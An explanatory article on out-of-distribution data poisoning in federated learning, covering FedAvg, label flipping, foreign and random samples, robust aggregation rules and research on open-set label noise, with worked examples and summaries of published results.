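# Out-of-distribution data poisoning in federated learning: foreign and random samples in client training sets

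## Federated training and the ways a client can corrupt its data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their holders. Each participant, called a client, might be a phone, a hospital or a bank. The client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changed copy to a central server, which combines the copies into one shared, or global, model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. Phones hold typed text that could train a next-word predictor and photos that could train an image classifier, but both are often too private to collect.

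Because the data stay with the client, only the client can check them. A client may train on out-of-distribution (OOD) samples, which are inputs that the task's data source would practically never produce. An OOD sample is foreign if it comes from another real dataset or from a class the task does not have, and random if it is generated noise. Some clients use such samples to damage the model, and others have collected their data carelessly, but the training computation is the same in both cases.

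### One round of federated averaging

For this purpose, a neural network is a long list of numbers called weights, and w denotes the current weights of the global model. The standard procedure, federated averaging (FedAvg), repeats the following round many times.

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends each of them w.
2. Client k splits its n_k samples into small batches. For each batch it computes the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the model's error on that batch (the gradient, with its sign reversed) and takes a small step that way. After one or more passes through its data it has its own weights, w_k.
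3. The client returns w_k to the server. The difference w_k − w is its update.
4. The server averages the updates, counting each client in proportion to its number of samples, and adds the result to w.

With n for the total number of samples that the chosen clients hold, the last step is

w_next = w + Σ_k (n_k / n) (w_k − w)

The fractions n_k / n add up to one, so this equals a weighted average of the client models, which is how McMahan and colleagues write it. If ten clients hold 600 images each and one of them changes a model parameter by 0.5 while the other nine leave it alone, the global parameter changes by 0.05. If that client holds 6,000 images instead, its share of the average rises from a tenth to more than half. A client that pads its dataset with irrelevant pictures therefore gains influence, at least where the server weights by sample count.

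Averaging the weights of separately trained networks may not produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images. Their average was a bad model when the two started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either classifier. In FedAvg, every client in a round starts from the same weights w.

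The training data never reach the server. McMahan and colleagues present this as the main attraction, and add that averaging does not require the sender's identity, so clients could even send their updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. Keeping the data from the server also makes corruption harder to defend against. Most defences against corrupted training data inspect the data and remove the outliers, as Rodríguez-Barroso, Martínez-Cámara and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dynamic Defense Against Byzantine Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*. A federated server cannot do this, so it has to judge the updates instead.

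Honest clients' updates also differ, because their data differ. In the independent and identically distributed (IID) case, samples are assigned to clients at random, so each client's average error equals, in expectation, the average error over all clients' data. In the non-IID case this equality fails, and a client's error can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall error. Most real clients have non-IID data. FEMNIST, a benchmark of about 805,000 handwritten characters, groups the characters by writer, and Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) note in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that the writers have distinct handwriting and contribute widely varying amounts. Researchers also create non-IID data artificially, for instance by giving each client only two of the ten digits.

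### Poisoned data, poisoned updates and the attacker's aim

*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López et al., 2022) sorts attacks on the global model by when they happen (in training or in use), their aim, which part of the system they corrupt, and whether they happen once or repeatedly. The aim and the corrupted part matter most for OOD samples.

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data, and the client then trains normally. The survey lists three varieties. Label flipping keeps the inputs and changes their labels. Sample poisoning alters the inputs, for example by adding a small pattern or some noise. The out-of-distribution attack introduces samples from outside the input distribution, which either come from another domain or consist of random noise. Names for these attacks vary. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025),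 for example, includes the insertion of irrelevant data points under "data injection".

In model poisoning, the attacker corrupts the update itself. The attacker may send random weights, or search for weights that serve the attack's purpose while staying close to the last global model. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2020) call data and model poisoning "almost equivalent" in practice, since poisoned data produce a poisoned model. One practical difference is that averaging over many clients tends to dilute the effect of a single client's poisoned data, so attackers often add model replacement, which means scaling up the update enough for its effect to survive the averaging.

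An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy in general, while a backdoor leaves accuracy on the task intact but makes the model give a chosen answer on chosen inputs. The survey's example is a face-recognition lock that works normally but also opens for five particular strangers, or for anyone in a polka-dot bow. Accuracy on clean test data reveals an untargeted attack but can miss a backdoor completely. The usual measure for a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label. The difference matters for foreign samples because a test set of digits contains no shoes, so a perfect score on it doesn't show how the model labels shoes.

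The survey also describes free riders, clients that want the reward for taking part without doing the training. They make up their updates at random, which has the same effect as an untargeted attack even though they don't intend to harm the model.

### Three ways to corrupt a set of digits

MNIST, the most common test dataset in this field, contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes from 0 to 9. A client that holds part of MNIST can corrupt its data in three ways that are easy to confuse.

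| What the client trains on | Input | Label | Kind of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handwritten 7 labelled 1 | Genuine task data | Wrong, though a right one exists | Label flipping |
| A picture of a shoe labelled 7 | A real object from elsewhere | No right one exists | Foreign sample |
| A square of random pixels labelled 7 | Noise | No right one exists | Random sample |

Every OOD sample still carries a label from the task. A digit classifier has ten outputs, and training compares them with a label for one of the ten digits. A client cannot add an eleventh output for "not a digit", because the server could then no longer average its model with the others. Anyone who adds an image of a shoe to the training set must therefore label it as a digit, either by hand or with a script.

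One way to label foreign images is to draw each label at random. Two near-identical shoes may then carry the labels 3 and 8, so the model has no rule to learn and can only memorise single images or spread its guesses evenly. Another way is to give all the foreign images one fixed label, say 7, which teaches the model the simple rule that anything similar is a 7. The last is to match classes by number. Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST, also numbers its classes from 0 to 9, so copying it in with its labels unchanged adds sneakers labelled 7 and trousers labelled 1. The model can learn these labels as a second task that shares its ten outputs with the first.

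Papers that describe an attack only as "out-of-distribution data" omit how the client labeled the samples, and results that seem to conflict may come from different labels on similar images.

### The same data as honest mistakes

Research on labelling errors makes much the same distinction, but without assuming an attacker. *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a dataset with two classes, jasmine (the plant) and cat. A cat labelled "jasmine" is closed-set label noise because its true class is in the dataset, whereas a zoo map labelled "cat" is open-set label noise because its true class is not. Such errors arise when someone searches for images by keyword and labels every result with that keyword. *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats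 closed-set noise as in-distribution data and open-set noise as out-of-distribution data.

Label flipping is thus deliberate closed-set noise, and foreign samples are open-set noise. Random samples fit less neatly, since an image of pure static has no true class, known or unknown, but Wang and colleagues include something close to it. They built the data for their experiments from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, by replacing some training images and keeping the labels. Some replacements came from other datasets, including the street-number photographs of SVHN. Others were CIFAR-10 images damaged almost beyond recognition, by adding heavy random noise, by turning 75% of the image black or white, or by shrinking it to 4 by 4 pixels and enlarging it again. Because the original labels were kept, the images from other datasets were in effect randomly labelled.

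Closed-set and open-set noise need different repairs. A method that finds a mislabelled 7 can change its label back to 7, but none of the available labels is correct for a shoe in a set of digits. Wang and colleagues argue that methods that try to infer the true label go wrong in such cases. The method of Zhao and colleagues therefore relabels the samples it classifies as closed-set and discards those it classifies as open-set. But it needs access to the individual images, so in federated learning only the client could run it.

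### Rules that limit outlying updates

The server can respond by replacing the average with another rule for combining updates. Researchers call a participant that may send anything Byzantine, after a classic problem in distributed computing. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a single Byzantine participant defeats any weighted average. If the attacker can anticipate the other updates, it subtracts their weighted sum from the result it wants, divides by its own weight, and sends that as its update. The average then equals the result the attacker wanted. Rules that prevent this are called robust aggregation, and five of them recur in the experiments on OOD data.

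The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values that clients propose for each weight of the model. The trimmed mean also works weight by weight, but drops a fixed fraction of the values at each end and averages the rest. Suppose five clients propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 9.0 to some weight. The mean is 1.96, the median is 0.2, and the trimmed mean with one value cut at each end is about 0.23. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires an upper bound on the share of attackers to determine how much to cut.

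Krum selects one client's update and discards all the others. With n clients, of which at most f are attackers, it adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the smallest sum. The sum includes only the nearest neighbours because otherwise some attackers could send extreme updates that pull the group's centre towards an accomplice's update. Krum's robustness guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n.

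Multi-Krum computes the same scores as Krum but averages the m best-scoring updates, so it uses more of the honest clients' work. Practitioners have long preferred it to Krum, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that this form is robust.

Bulyan, from *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to build a shortlist of updates. Then, for each weight, it averages the shortlisted values nearest their median. This second step guards against updates that are close to the others in total distance but far off in one weight. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients to withstand f attackers, so it needs seven to withstand one.

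Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, tested the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean against flipped labels. They divided the MNIST training images at random among machines and, on some machines, replaced every label y with 9 − y, so that a 7 became a 2. With 2 of 40 machines corrupted, a simple linear classifier's test accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. With 1 of 10 machines corrupted, a convolutional network fell from 94.3% to 77.3% under plain averaging, but only to 87.4% with the median and 90.7% with the trimmed mean. Both rules recovered most of the lost accuracy, though the network with the median still ended about seven points short. The random division of the data also favoured these rules, because it makes the honest updates resemble one another.

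### Why an honest client can resemble an attacker

All five rules treat distance from the other clients as a sign of trouble. That inference is sound if honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, as Blanchard and colleagues assume. Their list of practical causes of Byzantine behaviour includes biases in how the data are distributed among the machines, so on their view a client with unusual data is already a kind of failure.

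Bareilles and colleagues measure an aggregation rule by the squared distance between its output and the true average of the honest updates, divided by the spread of the honest updates around that average. The worst case of this ratio is the rule's robustness coefficient, and with f attackers among n clients, no rule can bring it below f / (n − 2f). For ten clients and one attacker, their bounds place the coefficient between 0.8 and about 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and about 2.6 for Multi-Krum averaging nine updates. The guarantee limits the error relative to the spread of the honest updates, so if the honest clients' data become more varied and the spread doubles, the permitted squared error also doubles.

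This spread causes two problems. A poisoned update can go unnoticed within it, a problem Sameera and colleagues stress for non-IID data, and an honest client's update can fall outside it. For example, a client may hold only 1s and 7s, or its owner may be the only one who writes 7 with a bar through it. The server then receives a vector far from the others but no images, just as it would from a client training on shoes. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues concede in their 2022 survey that untargeted attackers are sometimes hard to tell from clients with very particular training data.

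Checking the data on the client, where the images are, is still difficult. A common shortcut is to treat a sample as mislabelled if the model's error on it is large. According to *FedRG* (2026), networks eventually memorise wrong labels, so the error on them becomes small and the check misses them, while correct but difficult samples keep a large error and are discarded. *A Second Opinion for Every Label* (2026) adds that clients differ in both their mix of classes and their labelling mistakes, so the same disagreement between model and label can be stronger evidence of an error at one client than at another. For example, if the model predicts 1 for an image labelled 7, that is weaker evidence of a wrong label at a client that holds almost only 7s.

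Some methods, such as *FedPCA* (2025), try to distinguish clients with rare data from clients with wrong labels. The main experiments in *FedPCA* put wrong labels only among clients with common data, on the grounds that people label rare data more carefully. That seems plausible for scans of an uncommon disease, for example, but much less so for pictures that a client scraped from a search engine, where rare and irrelevant images come mixed together.

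## A worked example: one flipped label and one foreign sample in the same training step

A model with two weights is enough to show why a flipped label and a foreign sample change a client's update differently. Logistic regression, the simplest classifier for two classes, multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds the products and turns the sum into a probability p that the label is 1:

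p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

For a sample with input x and label y (0 or 1), the gradient of the usual training error is (p − y)x, and a training step moves the weights the opposite way. The label therefore sets the sign of the step, and the input determines which weights move. The figures in this example are hand calculations from this formula, not published experimental results.

Suppose training has reached w = (2, 0), so the model uses only the first number of the input. Genuine inputs look like (1, 0) and have the label 1. The last column shows the average of each sample's gradient and the gradients from nine honest clients, all of which hold the genuine sample.

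| Sample | Input | Label | p | Gradient | First component of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.881 | (−0.119, 0) | −0.119 |
| Flipped label | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.881 | (0.881, 0) | −0.019 |
| Foreign, no overlap | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.500 | (0, 0.5) | −0.107 |
| Foreign, overlapping | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.769 | (0.46, 0.61) | −0.061 |
| Foreign, unnormalised | (6, 8) | 0 | above 0.999 | (6, 8) | 0.49 |

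The genuine sample raises w₁ slightly. The flipped sample lowers w₁ by more than seven times as much, because the model already gives the correct label a fairly high probability and so has a large error on the wrong one. The first foreign sample changes only w₂, which the task does not use, while the overlapping foreign sample changes both weights.

The input (6, 8) points in the same direction as (0.6, 0.8) but is ten times as long. A client that forgets to divide pixel values of 0 to 255 by 255 produces similarly oversized inputs. Since p − y never exceeds 1 in magnitude, a flip on an input of length 1 cannot produce a gradient longer than 1, so this foreign sample is worse than any such flip.

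These results depend on the foreign samples having the label 0. With the label 1, the overlapping input gives a gradient of (−0.14, −0.19), which raises w₁ and so helps the task slightly. The unnormalised input gives almost no gradient, because the model already predicts 1.

### Dilution, and where training ends up

One client in ten with a flipped label reduces the average step on w₁ by about 84%, and the non-overlapping foreign sample reduces it by 10%. The step still goes in the right direction in both cases, and only the unnormalised sample reverses it.

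The difference grows over many steps. If one client in ten flips its label, the average gradient on w₁ is p − 0.9, so training stops once p reaches 0.9, at a w₁ of about 2.2. The model still classifies the input correctly, but its confidence can't rise above 0.9 because the same input keeps arriving with both labels. The foreign samples cause no permanent conflict, because training can lower w₂ until the model predicts 0 on them. Their gradient then fades and w₁ keeps rising. This happens even with the unnormalised sample, which at first lowers w₁.

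A test on genuine inputs would not detect the change in w₂. But for the input (0, 1), the model gave both labels equal probability before the attack and now confidently predicts 0.

Limiting the length of updates helps against only some of these samples. *AntiFLipper* (2025), which proposes a defence against label flipping, notes that flips can produce updates of ordinary size. If the server in the example shortens every gradient longer than 1 to length 1, the flipped sample's gradient doesn't change. The unnormalised sample's gradient shrinks from (6, 8) to (0.6, 0.8), which returns the average on w₁ to −0.047 and makes that sample less harmful than the flip.

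One attacker in ten is also a large share. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that an attacker who poisons data could plausibly control about 0.1% of clients in services with thousands to billions of devices. At that share, their strongest data poisoning lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% under plain averaging. They attribute the small drop to the server picking few clients per round, so many rounds contain no attacker.

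### Junk samples and inflated counts

A client can also pad its dataset to raise its weight in FedAvg. Suppose each of ten clients holds 100 genuine inputs, and one client flips all its labels and adds 900 copies of the harmless foreign sample (0, 1). That client's weight rises from 10% to 1,000/1,900, or 53%.

If every client sent a single gradient averaged over its data, the junk wouldn't help the attacker, because it would dilute the flipped samples within the client exactly as much as the higher weight amplified them. In FedAvg, however, a client makes whole passes through its data, so a client with ten times as many samples takes ten times as many steps. The 100 flipped samples then move the client's own w₁ about as far as before (if the steps are small), and the server multiplies that movement by 53% instead of 10%. Each honest client's share falls to about 5%. The combined change in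 w₁ goes from an increase of 1.9 to a decrease of about 41, in units of the learning rate divided by the batch size. Foreign samples that don't affect the task by themselves can therefore make flipped labels far more damaging.

An attacker may not even need foreign samples. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out that clients declare their own dataset sizes and the server cannot effectively check them. They trained 20 clients on CIFAR-10, with 2,500 images at each honest client and only 100 at each attacker, but weighted all clients equally. The attackers' images were genuine and correctly labelled. When 40% of the clients were attackers, this attack lowered accuracy by about 20% under Multi-Krum and under FABA, a rule that discards updates far from the mean. Flipping labels lowered accuracy by only 2–5%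 in the same comparison.

Declaring too many samples is cruder but can also defeat robust rules. In *Towards Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (2022), one attacker declares 10 million samples in a system where all clients together hold 60,000 MNIST images, which gives it over 99% of the weight. A weighted median returns the value with half the total weight on either side, so this client determines the result. The paper caps declared counts so that the largest 10% of clients never hold more than half the weight. With this cap, the median and trimmed mean stayed stable when 10% of clients attacked. Ignoring the counts also prevents this attack, but it lowered accuracy when nobody was attacking, especially with the median.

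Shejwalkar and colleagues also recommend a cap. Their attack enlarges its dataset by copying existing samples, adding random noise to the copies and flipping their labels. On CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST it had negligible effect with up to 1% of clients compromised, even when each compromised client held 1,000 times the average amount of data. More recently, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) proposed learning the clients' weights during training in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*.

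### Why random pixels still overlap with real images

The harmless foreign input is orthogonal to the genuine one. In a space of many dimensions, random noise is nearly orthogonal to the genuine input only if the noise is centred on zero, and pixel noise is not, because pixel values are never negative.

Overlap is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching pixels divided by the product of the two images' lengths. It is 0 for orthogonal images and 1 for images that differ only in brightness. If each pixel is an independent uniform draw from 0 to 1, the product of two matching pixels averages 1/4 and the square of one pixel averages 1/3. Two such noise images therefore have a cosine similarity near 0.75 even though they are independent, because their pixels have a positive mean. By a similar calculation, a noise image and a typical MNIST digit, which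 is mostly black, have a similarity of about 0.34.

Clients usually subtract the mean pixel value of the task's own images, which is about 0.13 for MNIST. The noise images still have a positive mean afterward, so the similarity between two of them only falls to about 0.62, whereas subtracting 0.5 from every pixel would bring it close to 0. If the noise images all carry one fixed label, they push the weights in much the same direction, almost like a single sample repeated many times.

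### When plain averaging beats robust rules

In the example all nine honest clients send the same gradient, so the coordinate-wise median is exactly (−0.119, 0) whatever the tenth client sends. Real clients send different gradients. Suppose three of the nine honest clients hold genuine images of a second class, at (0, 1) with the label 0. Their gradient is (0, 0.5), the same as the foreign sample's. The median of the second component is zero because most clients send zero for it, so the model never learns the second class. Plain averaging would keep the contributions of all three clients.

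Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) prove this weakness formally in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, which extends an earlier conference paper by Peng, Li and Ling. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, and A the largest such distance for a poisoned client. If a fraction δ of clients is poisoned, the squared gradient that remains after long training is of order δ²A² for plain averaging. For a robust rule it is of order ρ²ξ², where ρ is closely related to the robustness coefficient and is at least 0.125 when one client in ten is poisoned. No rule that treats all clients alike can guarantee a remaining squared gradient below the order of δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ². Plain averaging therefore does about as well as possible when honest gradients lie as far from the honest average as poisoned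 ones do.

The experiments used ten clients, one of them with flipped labels. For a linear classifier on MNIST, plain averaging was clearly the worst aggregation rule when the data were divided at random, but the best when each client held a single digit class. In the single-class case, no rule matched the accuracy without an attack, which is unsurprising because the flipped client was the only one with images of its class. The ranking in that case was the same for small neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

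As stated, the theorem does not cover foreign inputs, because Peng and colleagues define the attack as one that changes only labels. They also justify assuming a limit on how much gradients vary within a client by noting that the inputs stay clean. But the proof for plain averaging requires only that this variation and A are bounded, whatever the cause. In this example, A is 1.0 for the flipped label, 0.51 for the non-overlapping foreign sample, 0.85 for the overlapping one and 10.1 for the unnormalised one.

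For linear classifiers, Peng and colleagues bound A by the length of the clients' average input, poisoned clients included, provided no input value is negative, so the result should extend to foreign images on the same pixel scale. A hand calculation from the datasets' means and spreads gives a typical length of 9 for an MNIST digit, 13 for a Fashion-MNIST picture and 16 for a uniform noise image, so A grows by less than a factor of two. If pixel values are left at 0 to 255, A can be hundreds of times larger, and the case for plain averaging no longer holds. The theorem also covers only the error on honest clients' data, and plain averaging passes on everything the clients learn from the foreign samples.

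Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, favor robust rules. Their poisoned clients train as instructed but may draw data from any distribution, including foreign and random inputs. For a broad class of training problems, they prove that a trimmed mean combined with momentum (a running average of each client's gradients) reaches the lowest error that any comparable method can guarantee. The two results are compatible because Peng and colleagues assume a limit on the disturbance and Farhadkhani and colleagues do not. Which result applies to foreign images depends largely on whether something enforces the pixel scale, and the server cannot count on that if the attacker controls the preprocessing.

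### Where the example stops holding for deep networks

Part of the example also applies to a deep network. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) derives the error at each output as p − y and the gradient of the last layer's weights as this error times the activations, which are the outputs of the layer below. The activations take the place of x.

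Orthogonal inputs become much rarer, however. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so two sets of activations are orthogonal only if no unit is active for both inputs. A shoe and a digit both have edges, so they probably activate many of the same units. The foreign sample also changes the earlier layers, so it can alter the activations of genuine digits even where the two are orthogonal at the last layer.

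On the other hand, a large network has enough capacity to separate poisoned samples from genuine ones. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) considers a network that already gives the attacker's labels when the poisoned inputs are changed slightly. If the activations of all genuine and poisoned samples at some layer are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), that layer's weights can be changed so that the network gives the attacker's answers on the poisoned samples and keeps its original answers on the genuine ones. The required change grows as the poisoned and genuine activations get closer. For a flipped label on an input that honest clients also hold, the distance is zero and no such weights exist. The theorem does not establish that ordinary training finds such weights when they exist. *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against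 Inherent Label Noise* (Wei, Tao and colleagues, 2021) offers some experimental support, since adding randomly labelled images to training gave better results when the images were unrelated to the task than when they were blends of unrelated and task images.

The defence by Jebreel and colleagues relies on the lasting conflict that flipped labels cause. Honest clients and clients with flipped labels push the outputs for the true and false classes in opposite directions, so the errors at those two outputs stay large while the errors at the other outputs shrink. A client that trains on shoes may cause little conflict for this defence to detect, because no honest client has shoes with different labels.

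## Unrelated images with random labels: when foreign data do no harm

If foreign samples cause no lasting conflict with genuine ones, a large network should be able to train on many of them without losing accuracy. Wei and colleagues tested this in 2021 on a single, centrally trained network. Earlier work had generally treated open-set noise as harmful. Wang and colleagues, for example, argued that a street-number photograph among CIFAR-10 images harms what the network learns, whichever of the ten labels it carries. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, foreign images replaced 40% of the genuine ones, so the network also lost useful data. Wei and colleagues kept all the genuine images and added foreign ones.

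### Extra images from outside and inside the task

WRN-40-2, a 40-layer image classifier, was trained on the 50,000 genuine training images of CIFAR-10 plus extra images from one of two collections. Each extra image received one of the ten CIFAR-10 labels at random and kept it throughout training. The extra images were foreign samples when they came from 300K Random Images, which holds photographs of things outside the ten classes, and closed-set noise when they came from CIFAR-5m, which holds about six million synthetic images of those classes. The network and labelling method were the same in both cases.

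When the genuine images had clean labels, the unrelated images became harmless as their number grew. The CIFAR-class images lowered accuracy at every size tried, and the results varied widely over the five runs. Wei and colleagues then repeated the comparison after changing 40% of the genuine labels at random (symmetric noise). This time a large enough set of unrelated images raised accuracy above the level the network reached without them, while the CIFAR-class images still lowered it.

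Every training step used 128 genuine and 128 extra images, so the extra images made up half of the total whatever the size of the collection they came from. In a larger collection, each image came up less often. By a hand calculation, the network saw about 10 million extra images over its 200 passes through CIFAR-10, so each image would come up about 33 times in a collection of 300,000 but about 2,000 times in a collection of 5,000. The harm came from repeating a small set of foreign images very often.

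In the same paper, replacing 40% of the CIFAR-10 images with images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, left the network with 88.5% accuracy. Changing 40% of the labels instead left it with about 77.6%. Both networks had about 30,000 correctly labelled images to learn from, so the 11-point gap comes from the other 20,000.

*Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) gives partial support from a different kind of task, predicting a person's age from a photograph. When growing numbers of mislabelled samples were added to a fixed clean set, closed-set samples did considerably more damage than open-set ones. The support is only partial because all the images were still faces, and "open-set" meant that the true age lay outside the age ranges the model was comparing.

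### Why capacity is only part of the explanation

Wei and colleagues attribute the benefit to the network's limited capacity. Correct labels follow patterns that the network can learn once and reuse, but it has to memorise wrong labels one image at a time. If it must also memorise random labels on thousands of unrelated images, it takes longer to memorise the wrong labels on the genuine ones. Their measurements fit this account, since the network fitted the mislabelled genuine images more slowly when the set of unrelated images was larger. The account also explains why unrelated images improved accuracy only when the genuine labels were noisy, because with clean labels there is no harmful memorising to delay.

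But randomly labelled CIFAR-class images also take up capacity, and they lowered accuracy throughout, so the difference must come from what the network learns from the random labels. On average, uniformly random labels train the network to give each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. This does no harm when the image shows a shoe, because no test image resembles it, but when the image shows a cat, it conflicts with the genuine cats labelled "cat", just as a flipped label did in the two-weight example.

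The blending test mentioned earlier, in which purely unrelated images did best, supports the same conclusion. Each extra image was (1 − α) times an unrelated image plus α times a CIFAR-class image, and the genuine labels had 40% symmetric noise. But such a blend looks like a double exposure, so the test shows little about how closely a natural foreign image can resemble a class before it does harm.

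### Drawing new labels in every pass

A network eventually memorises any finite set of random labels, and the benefit then fades. Wei and colleagues therefore drew a new random label for each unrelated image in every epoch (one pass through the data). They named the method open-set regularization with dynamic noisy labels, or ODNL. Training minimises

(error on genuine images) + η × (error on unrelated images)

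where η sets the strength of the second term. With redrawn labels, 50,000 unrelated images worked about as well as the whole collection. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs.

| Corruption of the training set | Standard training | With ODNL |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of labels changed at random | 86.9% | 91.1% |
| 50% of labels changed at random | 69.5% | 82.5% |
| Labels in some classes changed to a similar class, with probability 40% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
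| 40% of labels changed, depending on the image | 68.4% | 85.4% |
| 40% of images replaced with CIFAR-100 images | 88.5% | 91.5% |

In the last row, randomly labelled foreign images reduce the damage from other foreign images. The randomly labelled images also raised the network's final accuracy from 68.2% to 72.4% on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with real labelling mistakes.

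Wei and colleagues also analysed how these images change the gradient. Suppose the network already gives an unrelated image a probability of 10% for each of ten classes. The error p − y is then −0.9 for the randomly drawn label and +0.1 for the other nine, so the gradient never vanishes and its direction changes with each draw. Wei and colleagues argue that this moves the network out of sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the error steeply, and into flat ones, which often go with better accuracy on new data. Their plots of the error around the final weights show a flatter minimum with ODNL than with standard training.

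They describe the disturbance as free of conflict with the gradients from genuine images. The comparison with CIFAR-5m and the blending test support this claim but do not prove it. The average disturbance, however, follows directly from the formula. Averaged over the random labels, the error at each output is p − 0.1, which is zero across all outputs only when the network gives all ten classes equal probability. Training therefore makes the network's predictions on unrelated images less confident.

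An older method, Outlier Exposure, helps to separate these effects. It trains the network directly to give every class equal probability on unrelated images, so it has the same average gradient as ODNL but no random labels. With 40% symmetric noise, accuracy was 77.9% under standard training, 78.1% with Outlier Exposure and 86.3% with ODNL, so the gain in accuracy seems to come from the randomness. Wei and colleagues also measured confidence on OOD images, using a threshold that 95% of genuine test images passed. Under standard training 92% of OOD images passed it too, compared with 25% for Outlier Exposure and 13% for ODNL, so the lower confidence seems to come from the average gradient. In the two-weight example, by contrast, a foreign sample with a fixed label led to a confident wrong answer.

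The unrelated images can also be pure Gaussian noise. With these, ODNL reached 80.2% under 40% symmetric label noise, compared with 82.0% with real photographs in the same test. Noise images may be less useful because they resemble one another, so the network can quickly learn to treat them all alike.

### One label for every foreign image

Whether foreign images do harm depends largely on whether their labels are uniformly random, as Wei, Tao and colleagues (2022) showed in a follow-up, *Open-Sampling*. They trained a network on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, in which a few classes hold most of the images, and gave every image from the 300K collection the label 9 (trucks), one of the rare classes. The network was less accurate than one trained without the extra images. The imbalance probably made this worse, because the foreign images vastly outnumbered the genuine trucks.

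The follow-up also contains a theorem on why uniform labels should be harmless. Let a be the share of genuine data in the mixture and K the number of classes. The probability of meeting input x with label y is then

P_mix(x, y) = a · P_task(x, y) + (1 − a) · P_out(x) / K

The last term is the same for every label, so it can't change which label is most probable for a given x. An ideal classifier, which always picks the most probable label, would make the same predictions as before.

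The theorem proves less than it seems to, because its formula does not require the extra images to be unrelated. It applies equally to the randomly labelled CIFAR-class images that lowered accuracy in 2021. If foreign images never coincide with genuine ones, P_out(x) is zero for every genuine x, so an ideal classifier would be safe even if all the foreign images were labelled "truck", but the real network was not. The theorem does not account for how a network trained on limited data carries over what it learns from foreign images to genuine ones.

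The experiments in *Open-Sampling* are more informative than the theorem. On the unbalanced data, drawing the labels uniformly improved accuracy, while drawing them in proportion to the original class sizes or strongly favouring the rare classes lowered it. Mildly favouring the rare classes worked best, raising accuracy from 71.6% to 77.6% when the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. Labels drawn once and kept did poorly with few extra images but nearly as well as redrawn labels with many, which agrees with the effect of collection size in 2021.

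### Labels that depend on the image

The labels in the 2021 experiments were unrelated to the images, which Wei and colleagues list as a limitation. People rarely mislabel images at random. For example, a wolf is far more likely than a teapot to be labeled a dog.

Such labels can even help. In *Unlocking the Power of Open Set*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2023) removed a fifth of the classes from a dataset, trained a network on the rest and used it to label images of the missing classes. On CIFAR-10 it labelled almost all dogs as cats. On MNIST it consistently labelled 7s as 2s, but gave 3s several different labels. The researchers then added the images that the network had labelled most confidently to the training set and trained again. Accuracy on the known classes rose on CIFAR-10, and rose more on the larger Tiny-ImageNet. Their explanation is that a few dogs among the cats give the network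 a broader concept of a cat, which does no harm as long as it doesn't have to recognise dogs.

The network's own labels can also be badly wrong. *FedBARE* (2026) studies federated training in which only the server has labelled images and the current model labels the clients' images. In one run on CIFAR-10, the six animal classes were known and the four vehicle classes unknown. The model labelled vehicles of different kinds "cat", so many of the foreign images came close to sharing one label even though nobody had attacked the system. Across 100 clients, the model was confident enough to select 89% of the vehicle images for training, but it selected only 61% of the animal images with their correct labels. *FedOpenMatch* also reports that images of unknown classes among clients' unlabelled data can severely degrade such training.

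### Unrelated images at every client

Several federated methods add unrelated images on purpose. *FedOS* (Mohamad, Neubert and Argayo, 2022) does so to help clients that hold only a few of the task's classes. A client with only cat images can reduce its error to zero by always predicting "cat", without learning what a cat looks like. The unrelated images give the client's model examples to distinguish from cats.

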